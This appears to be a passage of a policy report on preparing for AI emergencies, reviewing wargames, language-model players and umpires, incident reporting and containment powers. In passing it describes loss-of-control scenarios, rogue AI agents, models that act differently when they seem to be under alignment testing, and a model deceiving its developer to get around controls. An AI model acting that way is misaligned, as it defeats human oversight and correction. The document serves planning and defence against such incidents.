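Players disagreed about whether falling behind China mattered more than the danger of the technology itself. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often proposed helping AI companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Players also wanted a framework for dealing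 with these companies.

Some of the players in *Intelligence Rising* decide what China does, whereas in *Two Moonshots* the scenario determines it. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* began it in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gave it firmer rules the following year. Its three lead facilitators have since drawn lessons from 43 games they ran over nearly four years from September 2020.

Teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In each round they invest in research, which moves them along a predefined tree of technologies, and take political or commercial actions, some in secret. Adjudication is semi-rigid, and dice decide some results. All the teams are trying to develop "radically transformative AI". If one succeeds without enough work on safety, everyone may suffer the consequences.

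In the facilitators' experience, races made the games less stable, and good endings generally depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a lead in research is of little use if a rival can steal it. Governments and companies from the same country wanted different things, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

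The race is mostly an assumption of the game. Players are told that the technology is possible and given reasons to want it, so it isn't surprising that they compete for it. Repeating the game 43 times doesn't strengthen the evidence that real states will race, because every run starts from the same assumption. The damage that racing does to safety is also mostly an assumption. If safety and faster progress compete for the same budget, a team that is afraid of losing will tend to neglect safety, whatever its members believe. The importance of theft similarly depends on how easy the rules make it.

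The agreements are more informative, because no rule forces the teams to negotiate. Players had to decide that a treaty was worth having, choose what it would cover, and judge whether to trust the other side. But a treaty's survival depends partly on the odds the game gives an inspector of catching a cheat. The players may also be unusual, since many people who spend a day on a game about dangerous AI already think cooperation is necessary.

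The facilitators could separate the players' choices from the effects of the rules by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could make safety research require few resources in half the games, or let teams discover midway that the technology is 20 years further off than they thought. If the teams still raced and neglected safety, the players' choices would be more to blame. The facilitators drew their lessons from watching the games rather than from such an experiment. Those lessons are useful for showing how a race might go wrong, which suits a game that its designers use largely for teaching.

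### Congress, Canada and a Washington workshop

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a shorter exercise, held in July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Members of Congress wouldn't direct the response to such an attack, but they decide beforehand what the responders can spend and what information companies may lawfully share with them. One such decision is whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which keeps expiring.

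The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise closer to a loss-of-control emergency at a developer. The institute ran the crisis simulation in April 2025 at a symposium in Washington with people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, then signs of foreign interference, and then hints that China might have achieved AGI. Some played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China.

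One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan for every possible threat. He may be right, but a plan can still be useful if it covers only the first few hours, when the main questions are whom to call and what to switch off.

The Canadian government took a more direct part in its exercise than most governments. In the spring of 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) hosted a full day on possible AI futures. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess and address the most challenging scenarios immediately, because they are increasingly plausible and might arrive soon. CIGI describes the findings as preliminary. Hosting an exercise lets a government's own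 staff hear the findings first-hand instead of relying on a report.

### What recurs, and who was missing

Players in several exercises found that governments couldn't judge an AI system for themselves. In *Robot Insurgency*, they couldn't tell whose agent it was or what its goal was. In *Two Moonshots*, they couldn't check a company's claim to have built AGI, and in the European exercise they had to rely on what the developer told them about FlowGPT. Participants in the Washington workshop also struggled to verify their intelligence. This is probably the best-supported finding, because it appeared on both sides of the Atlantic and in crises that had little else in common.

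Players also kept asking for arrangements that somebody should have made earlier. The Americans in *Robot Insurgency* wanted a detailed response plan, and the Europeans wanted thresholds and agreements they could activate quickly. These requests are weaker evidence of poor preparation than they seem, because RAND's note-takers listen for missing capabilities and plans in every session and are likely to find some. Few players will say that the government was well prepared after two hours of handling a crisis that went badly. The requests are useful when they are specific enough for an official to carry out, like the one for a back channel to Beijing.

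Protecting infrastructure came up in both *Robot Insurgency* and the European sessions, and players in *Viral Uplift* reached a similar conclusion about public health. In each case players couldn't rely on stopping the AI system or the people misusing it, so they turned to limiting the damage. Ministers can start this work without waiting for AI companies or foreign governments to agree.

Views on cooperation with China depended on the scenario. Every group wanted to cooperate against rogue agents that threatened both countries, but players were divided in *Two Moonshots*, where China was the competitor. In a real AI emergency, American officials might not know for days which of these situations they were in, so they might not call Beijing as readily as the first report alone would suggest.

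Some findings came from only one scenario. Only the European officials had to act against a company that their own government had funded, and only *Robot Insurgency* made players wonder about an AI agent's psychology. Compromised communications came up in just one of that scenario's four sessions. A finding that appears once can still be important. One person noticing this problem is enough to justify checking whether a response plan depends on telephones that an attacker might control, and any planner can do that.

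It is less clear whether AI developers' staff took part. The *Robot Insurgency* players were officials and analysts, with no category for people from companies, and the European players were all officials. The specialists in *Viral Uplift* could have included company scientists. Girven mentions industry leaders among the players across the RAND series but doesn't name their employers, and NTI's exercise in Munich included people from industry. Someone always plays the companies in *Intelligence Rising*, but that person may never have worked for one.

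The developers' absence weakens the players' conclusions about companies more than their conclusions about hospitals or power grids. Officials asked for fast access to developers' expertise and information, but in most sessions nobody could tell them whether the information existed, how many engineers could work on the problem overnight, or what the company's lawyers would refuse to hand over. OpenAI took part in CISA's 2024 exercises, but those simulated a cyberattack. There doesn't seem to be a public account of an exercise in which cabinet-level officials and a frontier developer's duty staff worked through a loss of control together.

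## Judging what an exercise has shown

Suppose a reader learns from an after-action report that players took too long to warn a hospital. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the organisers wanted to train people, find gaps in a plan, or predict how a government or company would behave.

To show that an exercise trained anyone, organisers have to test the same people again later, because feedback forms show only whether people liked the exercise. If duty managers needed 50 minutes to reach CISA in March and 15 minutes in an unannounced drill in September, the exercise may have helped. The managers may also have improved through ordinary work, so it's worth comparing them with colleagues who missed the March exercise.

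Showing that a plan has a gap takes much less evidence. If the duty manager opens the contact list and finds no night-time number for CISA, one exercise is enough to establish the gap, and anyone who doubts the finding can check the list. But an exercise that finds no gaps is weak evidence that the plan works, because the scenario may not have tested the part that would fail.

Prediction needs the most evidence: many games, players who resemble the real decision-makers, and a comparison with what such decision-makers actually do. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* treats a match between predicted and real outcomes as the sign that a game has some validity. For AI catastrophes, there are so far almost no real outcomes to compare.

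### Why four games can't give a probability

All four groups in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* wanted to work with China against the rogue agents. If only half of all possible groups of American officials would want this, four groups picked at random would still all want it one time in 16 (0.5⁴), so the unanimous result does not rule out a true share of about 50 percent.

That calculation is generous, because RAND didn't pick its groups at random from the people who might hold office in a crisis. Its 50 players also count as four observations rather than 50, since people in the same room persuade each other. Another hundred games with similar players would show more precisely what such players do, but not how they differ from a real cabinet. The real decision might also depend on one president who disagrees with all of them.

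Reddie and Goldblum observe in Lawfare that both designers and participants tend to believe a game's results apply generally. Reddie and Goldblum think a single seminar-style game can help explore a problem but can't support general conclusions. This limit doesn't apply to the finding that a phone number was missing, because the contact list would have been the same whoever played.

### What can distort the result

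Designers can build their own theory of the world into a game without noticing. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions of RAND designed rival games about the Cold War in the 1950s. The mathematicians in one division thought numbers could predict international politics, while the social scientists in the other saw politics as an art and wanted to study people's judgement. A player in either game would have had trouble discovering that its designers were wrong. *Intelligence Rising*, a more recent game, has a similar built-in assumption that there is a race.

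An exercise's results also depend on who takes part. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, writes that senior civilian leaders seldom take part in the Pentagon's wargames, and that a colonel or somebody more junior may play them. A colonel may decide differently because he or she won't have to defend the decision to Congress or win the next election. AI exercises probably have a further bias, because officials who dismiss the danger are likely to decline the invitation. The participants may then agree that the risk is serious because those who disagree didn't attend.

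Players also know that nobody will die or lose their job. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) says that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A player who wants to wait for more information seems to be wasting a two-hour session, but a real minister might wait a week. Exercises may therefore exaggerate how readily officials would order a data centre to shut down.

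The adjudicator, or umpire, who decides what each move achieves, can steer the players without meaning to. Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work Epstein (2026) discusses in *Thumb on the scale*, calls the adjudicator the "dominant player" because these decisions control the reality that everyone else sees. *Wargame Pathologies*, from the research organisation CNA, describes umpires who break a game's rules because they have lost track of their own assumptions, and advises them to write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. A sponsor can have even more influence by choosing the umpires, the question and the final wording of the report. Even an honest sponsor can skew an exercise. For example, an agency that has just bought a new warning system may never suggest a scenario in which the system is down.

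Some researchers have tested whether the choice of method changes the answer. *Evidence of the unthinkable* uses both a wargame and a survey to study whether having nuclear weapons tailored for limited use makes a conflict more likely to escalate. Having these weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. In both, people used lower-yield weapons in place of higher-yield ones. This is a good reason to trust the result about substitution more than the one about escalation, though the comparison doesn't show which method is closer to how leaders behave.

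Such tests are uncommon. League and Dawson found that most of the games they reviewed that were labelled analytic had too few control games and did not properly account for error, bias or chance. They sympathise with the designers, because controlling for everything would take more games than even a well-funded team could run with human players.

Practitioners reply that critics misunderstand what games are for. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, says that good designers treat a wargame as an expensive, one-time research project, and that the ending may matter less than how the players got there. Epstein summarises the views of a panel of 16 specialists in crisis exercises, who agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important but would not call realism essential. Both replies are reasonable when a game is used for training or for finding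 gaps. They are much less useful to a minister who has been told that players "usually escalated", because that is a claim about outcomes, and ministers are more likely to remember it than a careful account of the discussion.

### Language models as players

Some researchers hope to solve the shortage of games by replacing the players with AI. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system of this kind that can run a text-based game from start to finish.

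The program gives each player model the story so far and a persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist, and asks what it would do. If several models form a team, their leader combines the answers. Another model, called the control, turns the two sides' plans into an account of what happens next, and the program adds this to the story before the next turn. Hogan and Brennen got plausible outside events, such as riots that no leader ordered, by adding just the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the control's instructions. A person can take any of these roles. The program can run on a gaming laptop, so an agency does not have to send a secret scenario to an AI company.

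Snow Globe played through a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. Hogan and Brennen also had it play 60 games in which two fictional countries wanted the same province. They told some leaders (the doves) to avoid war at all costs and others (the hawks) to pursue their goals even if that required war.

| Leaders | Games that ended in armed conflict |
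|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one war and four could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 is too large for that. Hogan and Brennen treat the personas' effect on the outcome as a sign of realism, though they caution against relying on the raw probabilities. It's a modest sign, because the hawks had written permission to start a war. The 70 percent figure comes from one model with one set of instructions, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often hawkish governments fight.

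### Do AI players escalate too much?

Early studies suggested that they do. In one experiment described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), researchers put five models into simulated crises. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis during a game. In a separate comparison of seven models, the amount of escalation varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

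In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now old models. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action from a list of 30, so it could bluff. No model gave way or withdrew, however badly it was doing, although some reduced the level of violence. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

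Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, while Claude won every open-ended game but a third of those with a deadline. A designer who had tried only one kind of game would have described GPT-5.2 as either passive or ruthless, depending on which kind.

League and Dawson expected their AI players to escalate as well, since Payne's had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. They put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals. The models found a way out of the crisis, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which League and Dawson told the same side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

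These results could mean that escalation comes from the objective a designer sets. In an essay that League and Dawson discuss, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right. They played each version only a few times, and unlike in Payne's game, their players had no set goals at first and could propose any move instead of choosing from a list.

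Whether AI players behave like people matters even more for emergency planners. An earlier comparison with national security experts, which Payne summarises, found the models significantly more aggressive than the human players and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares simulated organisations with the historical record. In its simulation of the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American government programme that gives researchers access to computing power, AI agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, whereas the real companies had each committed separately to the programme. The paper cites a review which found that 15 of 35 studies of simulated agents made no such comparison and relied only on subjective judgements that the output was realistic.

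A model may also answer differently when it seems to be taking a safety test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. If so, its behaviour in a game that looks like such a test may not carry over to real use.

In an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), Panda and Reddie conclude that calling a game with only AI players a wargame is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think. Cohen agrees, and points out that AI players don't hold grudges against the facilitator or forget things as people do. That matters in an AI emergency, when the duty manager at 2 a.m. may be tired and have forgotten half the plan. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Shall We Play a Game?* that models were rapidly approaching expert skill in strategic planning, but greater skill could make a model a worse substitute for that manager.

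### Language models as adjudicators

Epstein tested whether AI umpires give consistent rulings. He used 378 scripted player actions from nine games about a July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He kept every die roll the same and changed only how the umpire set the target that the roll had to reach.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own target, chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

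Epstein then had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 judge the same actions again. They reversed 3 to 6 percent of their own results when they had to start from the rulebook's target, and 14 to 16 percent when they could set the target freely. Swapping one company's model for the other's raised the share of reversed results by only about 3 percentage points, and with nine games that difference may be due to chance. An organiser who uses an AI umpire should therefore worry more about the umpire's instructions than about which company made it.

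Most of these changes did not show in the totals. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight because some changes turned failures into successes and others did the reverse. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time a model judged the games again.

Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and a flawed rulebook can give the same wrong answer every time. He also didn't test human umpires, who may reverse themselves just as often, so the experiment supports recording how an umpire reached each ruling more than it supports preferring people to models.

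### Should these games need a safety case?

Riedl and Matlin (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response unless it has an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their main concern is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world, so the same mistake can shape both.

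They name five ways in which such a game can fail. In a game about an attack on the power grid, the failures might look like this:

- *Decision laundering.* Officials who have already decided to cut off a foreign AI company present the decision as something the game discovered, and nobody has to take responsibility for it.
- *Adjudication opacity.* The control model rules that the backup generators failed, and nobody can find out why.
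- *Role collapse.* The criminal, the grid operator and the minister all begin to reason like the same helpful assistant.
- *Escalation through adjudication.* A minister sends a cautious warning to a foreign government, and the control model decides that it provokes an attack. The crisis gets worse although no player chose to escalate.
- *Failure of strategic imagination.* The AI criminals try only well-known tricks, so the defenders look better prepared than they are.

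The case for using these games anyway is that they are easy to repeat. League and Dawson's puzzle, for example, needs four versions of the game, with or without a set objective and with either a list of moves or free moves. Playing each version a hundred times would take nearly eight years at RAND's rate of 52 sessions a year. AI players could finish all 400 games quickly, and the results would probably show which change had made them use nuclear weapons.

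But repetition reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose real duty managers would call the government within an hour 40 percent of the time, and AI players do so 90 percent of the time. In twenty games, the AI players' rate might fall anywhere between 75 and 100 percent. In ten thousand games, it would be very close to 90 percent, which is still 50 points too high but looks far more convincing. Cheap games also make it easier for a sponsor to keep playing until it gets the result it prefers. Even Hogan and Brennen's two doves went to war once in 20 games, and a sponsor who wanted a warning about war could show only that game.

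Riedl and Matlin are therefore right about any game whose result is a probability or a claim about what people would do. A safety case for such a game would have to include at least a comparison with human players in the same scenario, a reason for every ruling, and evidence that a different model would lead to the same conclusion. Human wargames don't have to meet this standard, though perhaps some should. But their players are at least human, like the people they represent.

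Their rule goes too far if it also covers ideas that somebody can check without relying on the game. If an AI player notices that the hospital's emergency telephones depend on the same cloud company as its laboratory, an engineer can confirm this in an afternoon, regardless of how the idea arose. Designers could also use AI players to find out before the exercise whether an inject has only one sensible answer. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends moving from prediction to exploration in policy simulations, because nobody can settle whether to trust a simulation used for prediction.

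Riedl and Matlin do support one use of open-ended wargames today, stress-testing AI agents that might influence real decisions. League and Dawson also want AI in wargames for this reason. A ministry that plans to let a model advise its crisis team needs to learn how that model behaves, so it doesn't matter that the model is a poor imitation of a person. Riedl and Matlin think passing such a test would still not be a safety case, because a wargame can expose failures but can't rule them out.

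### A checklist for after-action reports

An outsider who has only the published report can still check most of what matters:

1. **Question.** Did the organisers say what they wanted to find out, and could the answer have embarrassed the sponsor?
2. **Players.** Which organisations and ranks took part, who played whom, and who declined to come?
3. **Assumptions.** Which findings did the scenario already contain?
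4. **Rulings.** Who decided what happened, by what method, and how many rulings does each main finding depend on?
5. **AI.** If models played or judged, which ones were they, what were their instructions, and did the organisers report every run?
6. **Claims.** Does the report keep to gaps that somebody can verify, or does it also estimate how people would behave?
7. **Follow-up.** Does each recommendation have a named owner and a date, and has anyone tested the remedy since?

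The fourth question resembles Epstein's proposal that anyone who publishes AI-judged results should briefly explain how the judging worked. Few reports will answer all seven questions, but a missing answer doesn't make a finding false. For example, a report can still be right about the telephone number even if it doesn't list its players.

The follow-up question matters most, because even an accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it, as happened with most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. For problems more serious than a missing phone number, the second test should use different staff and a changed scenario, since returning players may repeat the answers they learned in the first exercise.

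## Writing the contingency plan

Exercises show planners where people get stuck, and the contingency plan sets out what those people should do next time. It should be short, because a tired duty manager may have to follow it at 2 a.m. Wasil and colleagues suggest including flowcharts, clear instructions for the most important actions, and contact details for officials, AI companies and computing providers. They cite the US Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook* as an example. A firefighter at a crashed tanker can use it to look up the number on the tanker's warning sign and find out how far away to keep the public, without having to understand the chemical.

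A 2024 study found that a warning about AI could fail at several points. Officials might never hear about the threat. A junior official who did hear might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why faster AI research was a national security problem. Even if the warning reached the right person, there might be no plan to follow.

### What official plans already cover

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Homeland Security Secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Senior staff of the national security adviser, the Secretary of State, the director of the FBI and other officials must help. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment, which treats AI as one of six hazards, along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

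The act also requires an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which divide disaster work among federal agencies. According to the U.S. Code, each annex must contain a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. A strategy for feeding and sheltering people would be as useful after an AI-caused blackout as after an earthquake. But a general annex would satisfy the law, so the act doesn't require anyone to work out how to stop an AI model.

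The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 would help more in the first hours of an attack on the power grid. Under it, the FBI investigates the attackers, CISA helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies intelligence. The company under attack runs its own repairs. These roles suit an attack by criminals using an AI model better than one by a runaway model, because the runaway model's developer could be a victim, a suspect and the best source of help. CISA published a draft update of the plan for comment in December 2024.

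In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, and to report by the end of January 2027. Congressman Harrigan proposed going further. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Pentagon to rehearse crises that advanced AI could cause, write plans for them, and identify any legal powers, staff or contacts it lacks. The plans would have to explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and with the owners of large computing clusters, who may be the only people able to switch off a model that its developer can't reach.

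Harrigan offered this in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it has no force unless Congress includes it in the final version. The Pentagon would also be an awkward choice to lead the response to a domestic emergency, because federal law limits what soldiers can do inside the United States.

Britain's planning has moved more slowly than its testing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) explains that the National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. The science department has a separate AI register that includes loss of control. When a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government, Narayan (2026), in a reply also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described research and up to £27 million in grants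 but named no mechanism.

By October the UK government had started on a contingency plan. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually handle. A month later the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) warned that the country was seriously underprepared for growing risks in general.

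In June 2025 the EU adopted a blueprint for cyber crises that sets out how national cyber agencies and EU bodies should work together in a large incident, whatever tools the attackers use. China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025, and the new version mentions AI security among the risks officials must manage. Neither document explains in detail how to stop an AI model.

### Detection

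Only a developer's staff can see what a model does during training and what customers ask it to do. Governments can learn some things without them. Spies may learn that a foreign state plans to steal a model, official testers can examine any publicly released model, and a water company may report an unfamiliar kind of attack. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best.

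Wasil and colleagues propose that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, and that resident inspectors work inside companies whose systems affect national security. The inspectors would attend staff meetings as well as read test results, because researchers may notice something alarming outside a formal test. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but it didn't require researchers to tell anyone about such observations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal testers now see unreleased models only by agreement, and there is no public sign of either the interviews or the inspectors. The SAFE AI Act would create similar inspectors if Congress passed it.

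The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to detect incidents from outside the companies. According to Longterm Wiki, the centre's work includes a prototype called the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for real cases of AI systems escaping control. Such an observatory can find only incidents that leave public traces, so it can't replace access to a developer's records.

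The plan also has to define triggers for a response that a duty manager can recognise without a debate. "The model has started a program outside its permitted network" works better than "the model may be misaligned". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and duration, from a brief deviation to a permanent loss. A plan could use a similar scale, so that a small escape leads to a phone call and a large one to a meeting of ministers.

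The plan's top severity levels need to be reserved for rare incidents. According to POST, the British Parliament's science office, the National Cyber Security Centre rated 204 of the 429 cyber incidents in its 2025 review "nationally significant". If every incident with that rating triggered the full plan, ministers would have to meet about four times a week.

### Notice

A developer that detects a problem has to decide whom to tell and when. California has had a legal deadline for reporting since January 2026, and New York will have one from January 2027. The Paypers reported the New York terms in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Several other rules and proposals set shorter deadlines for different kinds of incidents.

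| Rule or proposal | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for advanced AI models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |
| EU cybersecurity rules for essential services | 24 hours for an early warning |
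| China's cyber incident rules | 1 hour for critical infrastructure operators, in the more serious cases |
| *A proposal for an incident regime* | Immediately, and at most 24 hours |

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a regime in which a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system, with claims about why the system is safe. Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model couldn't reach the internet and then found that it could, the developer would have to report this even if the model had done no harm. The government would hear about near misses, but it would need enough staff to sort through them.

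The state deadlines are too slow for a crisis that unfolds in hours. In the first grid example, the criminals shut down substations two days after the developer's staff noticed odd requests. Even if those requests had counted as a reportable incident, a developer that used its full 72 hours would have told New York a day after the blackout, and one that used California's ordinary deadline would have reported nearly two weeks after the blackout.

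California's 24-hour rule is better, but it applies only once the developer realises that lives are in danger. Loss of control counts as a critical incident in California only if it kills or injures somebody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that quietly ran programs on a cloud company's machines might not meet either test. The reports also go to state offices, which can't investigate a foreign government or send federal specialists.

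The written reports these laws require after 15 days can still help regulators spot a fault that several companies have had. But staff can't write an accurate report in an hour, so the plan should add an early phone call rather than bring the report forward. The caller should say what happened, what is still running and who may be affected, and should be free to say that the cause is unknown.

In the United States, it is less clear who would answer. Wasil and colleagues proposed at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, perhaps by adding specialists to the lines that CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already run. No such hotline seems to exist. Emil Michael is building a reporting system for the Super Intelligence Force. The force's leaders have warned that they won't tolerate "delayed notification", Stan reports, but they haven't defined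 what counts as a delay. Until they do, a developer's plan should list phone numbers for a named official and a deputy, and someone should ring both every few months.

### Who leads

Government plans usually decide who leads the response by the kind of disaster, but the cause of an AI incident may be unknown for days, so it makes more sense to decide by the effect. If hospitals lose their laboratory systems, the health department leads the treatment of patients, whether the cause was a criminal, a foreign state or a model acting on its own. A separate official takes charge of finding and stopping the model.

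Presidents can divide these jobs among federal agencies as they choose. Under a 2003 directive, the Homeland Security Secretary coordinates the federal response to major domestic incidents, so that department leads by default. But the Super Intelligence Force is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, whose agencies face legal limits on collecting information about Americans. An official following both sets of instructions could reasonably contact either office.

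Wasil and colleagues wanted a permanent AI emergency office that would forecast dangerous abilities, write the plans, stay in touch with developers and alert the president. The task force does some of this, but its first job is to settle policy within 120 days, and nobody has announced a duty desk for it. Even a permanent office may not stay staffed. The study's model, the White House pandemic office that Congress created after Covid-19, had lost almost all its staff by the summer of 2025.

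In Britain, one department normally leads in a crisis and the Cabinet Office brings ministers together. The government's manual for this system, *The Amber Book*, is written for departments and public agencies, so an AI company reading it would have to work out its own role. The science department would be a natural choice to lead the response to a runaway model because the AI Security Institute is part of it, but the National Cyber Security Centre leads on cyberattacks.

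Only the company can decide who leads its side of the response. The duty manager needs written permission to stop a model without asking the chief executive, who may be asleep or worried about a launch. The plan should also protect duty managers who stop a model over a fault that turns out to be harmless, because otherwise they will wait until they are sure of the danger.

### Containment

Wasil and colleagues recommend that, in the first 48 hours of their loss-of-control scenario, the government halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. These steps are sensible, but the company would have to carry out the first two, and the study doesn't establish that officials could force it to do so that quickly. The study's later suggestions, such as a national AI project or a treaty with China, are choices for a president and would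 take months or years.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can halt the model output of a job (a task running on the company's computers, such as a training run) within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is quick enough for almost any emergency, but the 35 seconds start only when the order is given. If monitoring staff take four hours to notice a problem and managers argue for another two, the output continues for just over six hours. A halt also can't undo messages the model has already sent, or stop programs it has started on somebody else's machines.

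Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Standard tools such as firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough. If a thief has copied the weights, or the developer has published them, there is no central machine to shut down. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus mainly on preventing theft, for example by keeping the most dangerous models in data centres with no internet connection.

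Governments can carry out part of the response without the developer. CISA can order most civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous system, but it can't order private companies to do so. With a warrant, the FBI can seize a server or delete software from it remotely. In 2021 a court let agents remove hackers' software from hundreds of American machines before telling the owners.

If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can also give power companies emergency orders for up to 15 days at a time. The law covers a "malicious act" carried out by electronic means. That clearly includes an attack by criminals using a model, but lawyers might dispute whether it includes an attack by a model that nobody told to attack.

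No American law plainly lets officials order a developer to switch off a model in an emergency. In practice the White House has a lot of influence, and it has required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. But a company that objected could go to court, and planners can't predict how quickly a judge would rule. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that such a requirement has support from both parties and some companies, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. A switch for one developer's model is a more realistic aim.

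The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has made the fullest case for emergency powers. In September 2025 it published 34 proposals for a British AI bill, based on a framework of anticipation, prevention, preparation and response adapted from biological security. According to Whittaker's law-firm summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the proposals would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

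The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that without new powers ministers might be "scrambling to find levers" when they needed action within hours. He accepts that Britain probably won't control how companies build their models, and plans for the consequences. This approach suits a country whose most important AI suppliers are American, though ministers who could cut off a model's British customers would still have trouble stopping a training run in the United States.

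Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, UK ministers already have a broad power to make temporary emergency regulations when existing law isn't enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament can end them sooner. No government has used this power, even for Covid-19, so a plan that relied on it would be untested in that respect. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review of the act. It is also considering AI-related changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including on loss of control.

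In the EU, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These measures would remove a dangerous product from the European market, but officials would normally gather evidence and talk to the developer first, so they aren't suited to the first night of an emergency.

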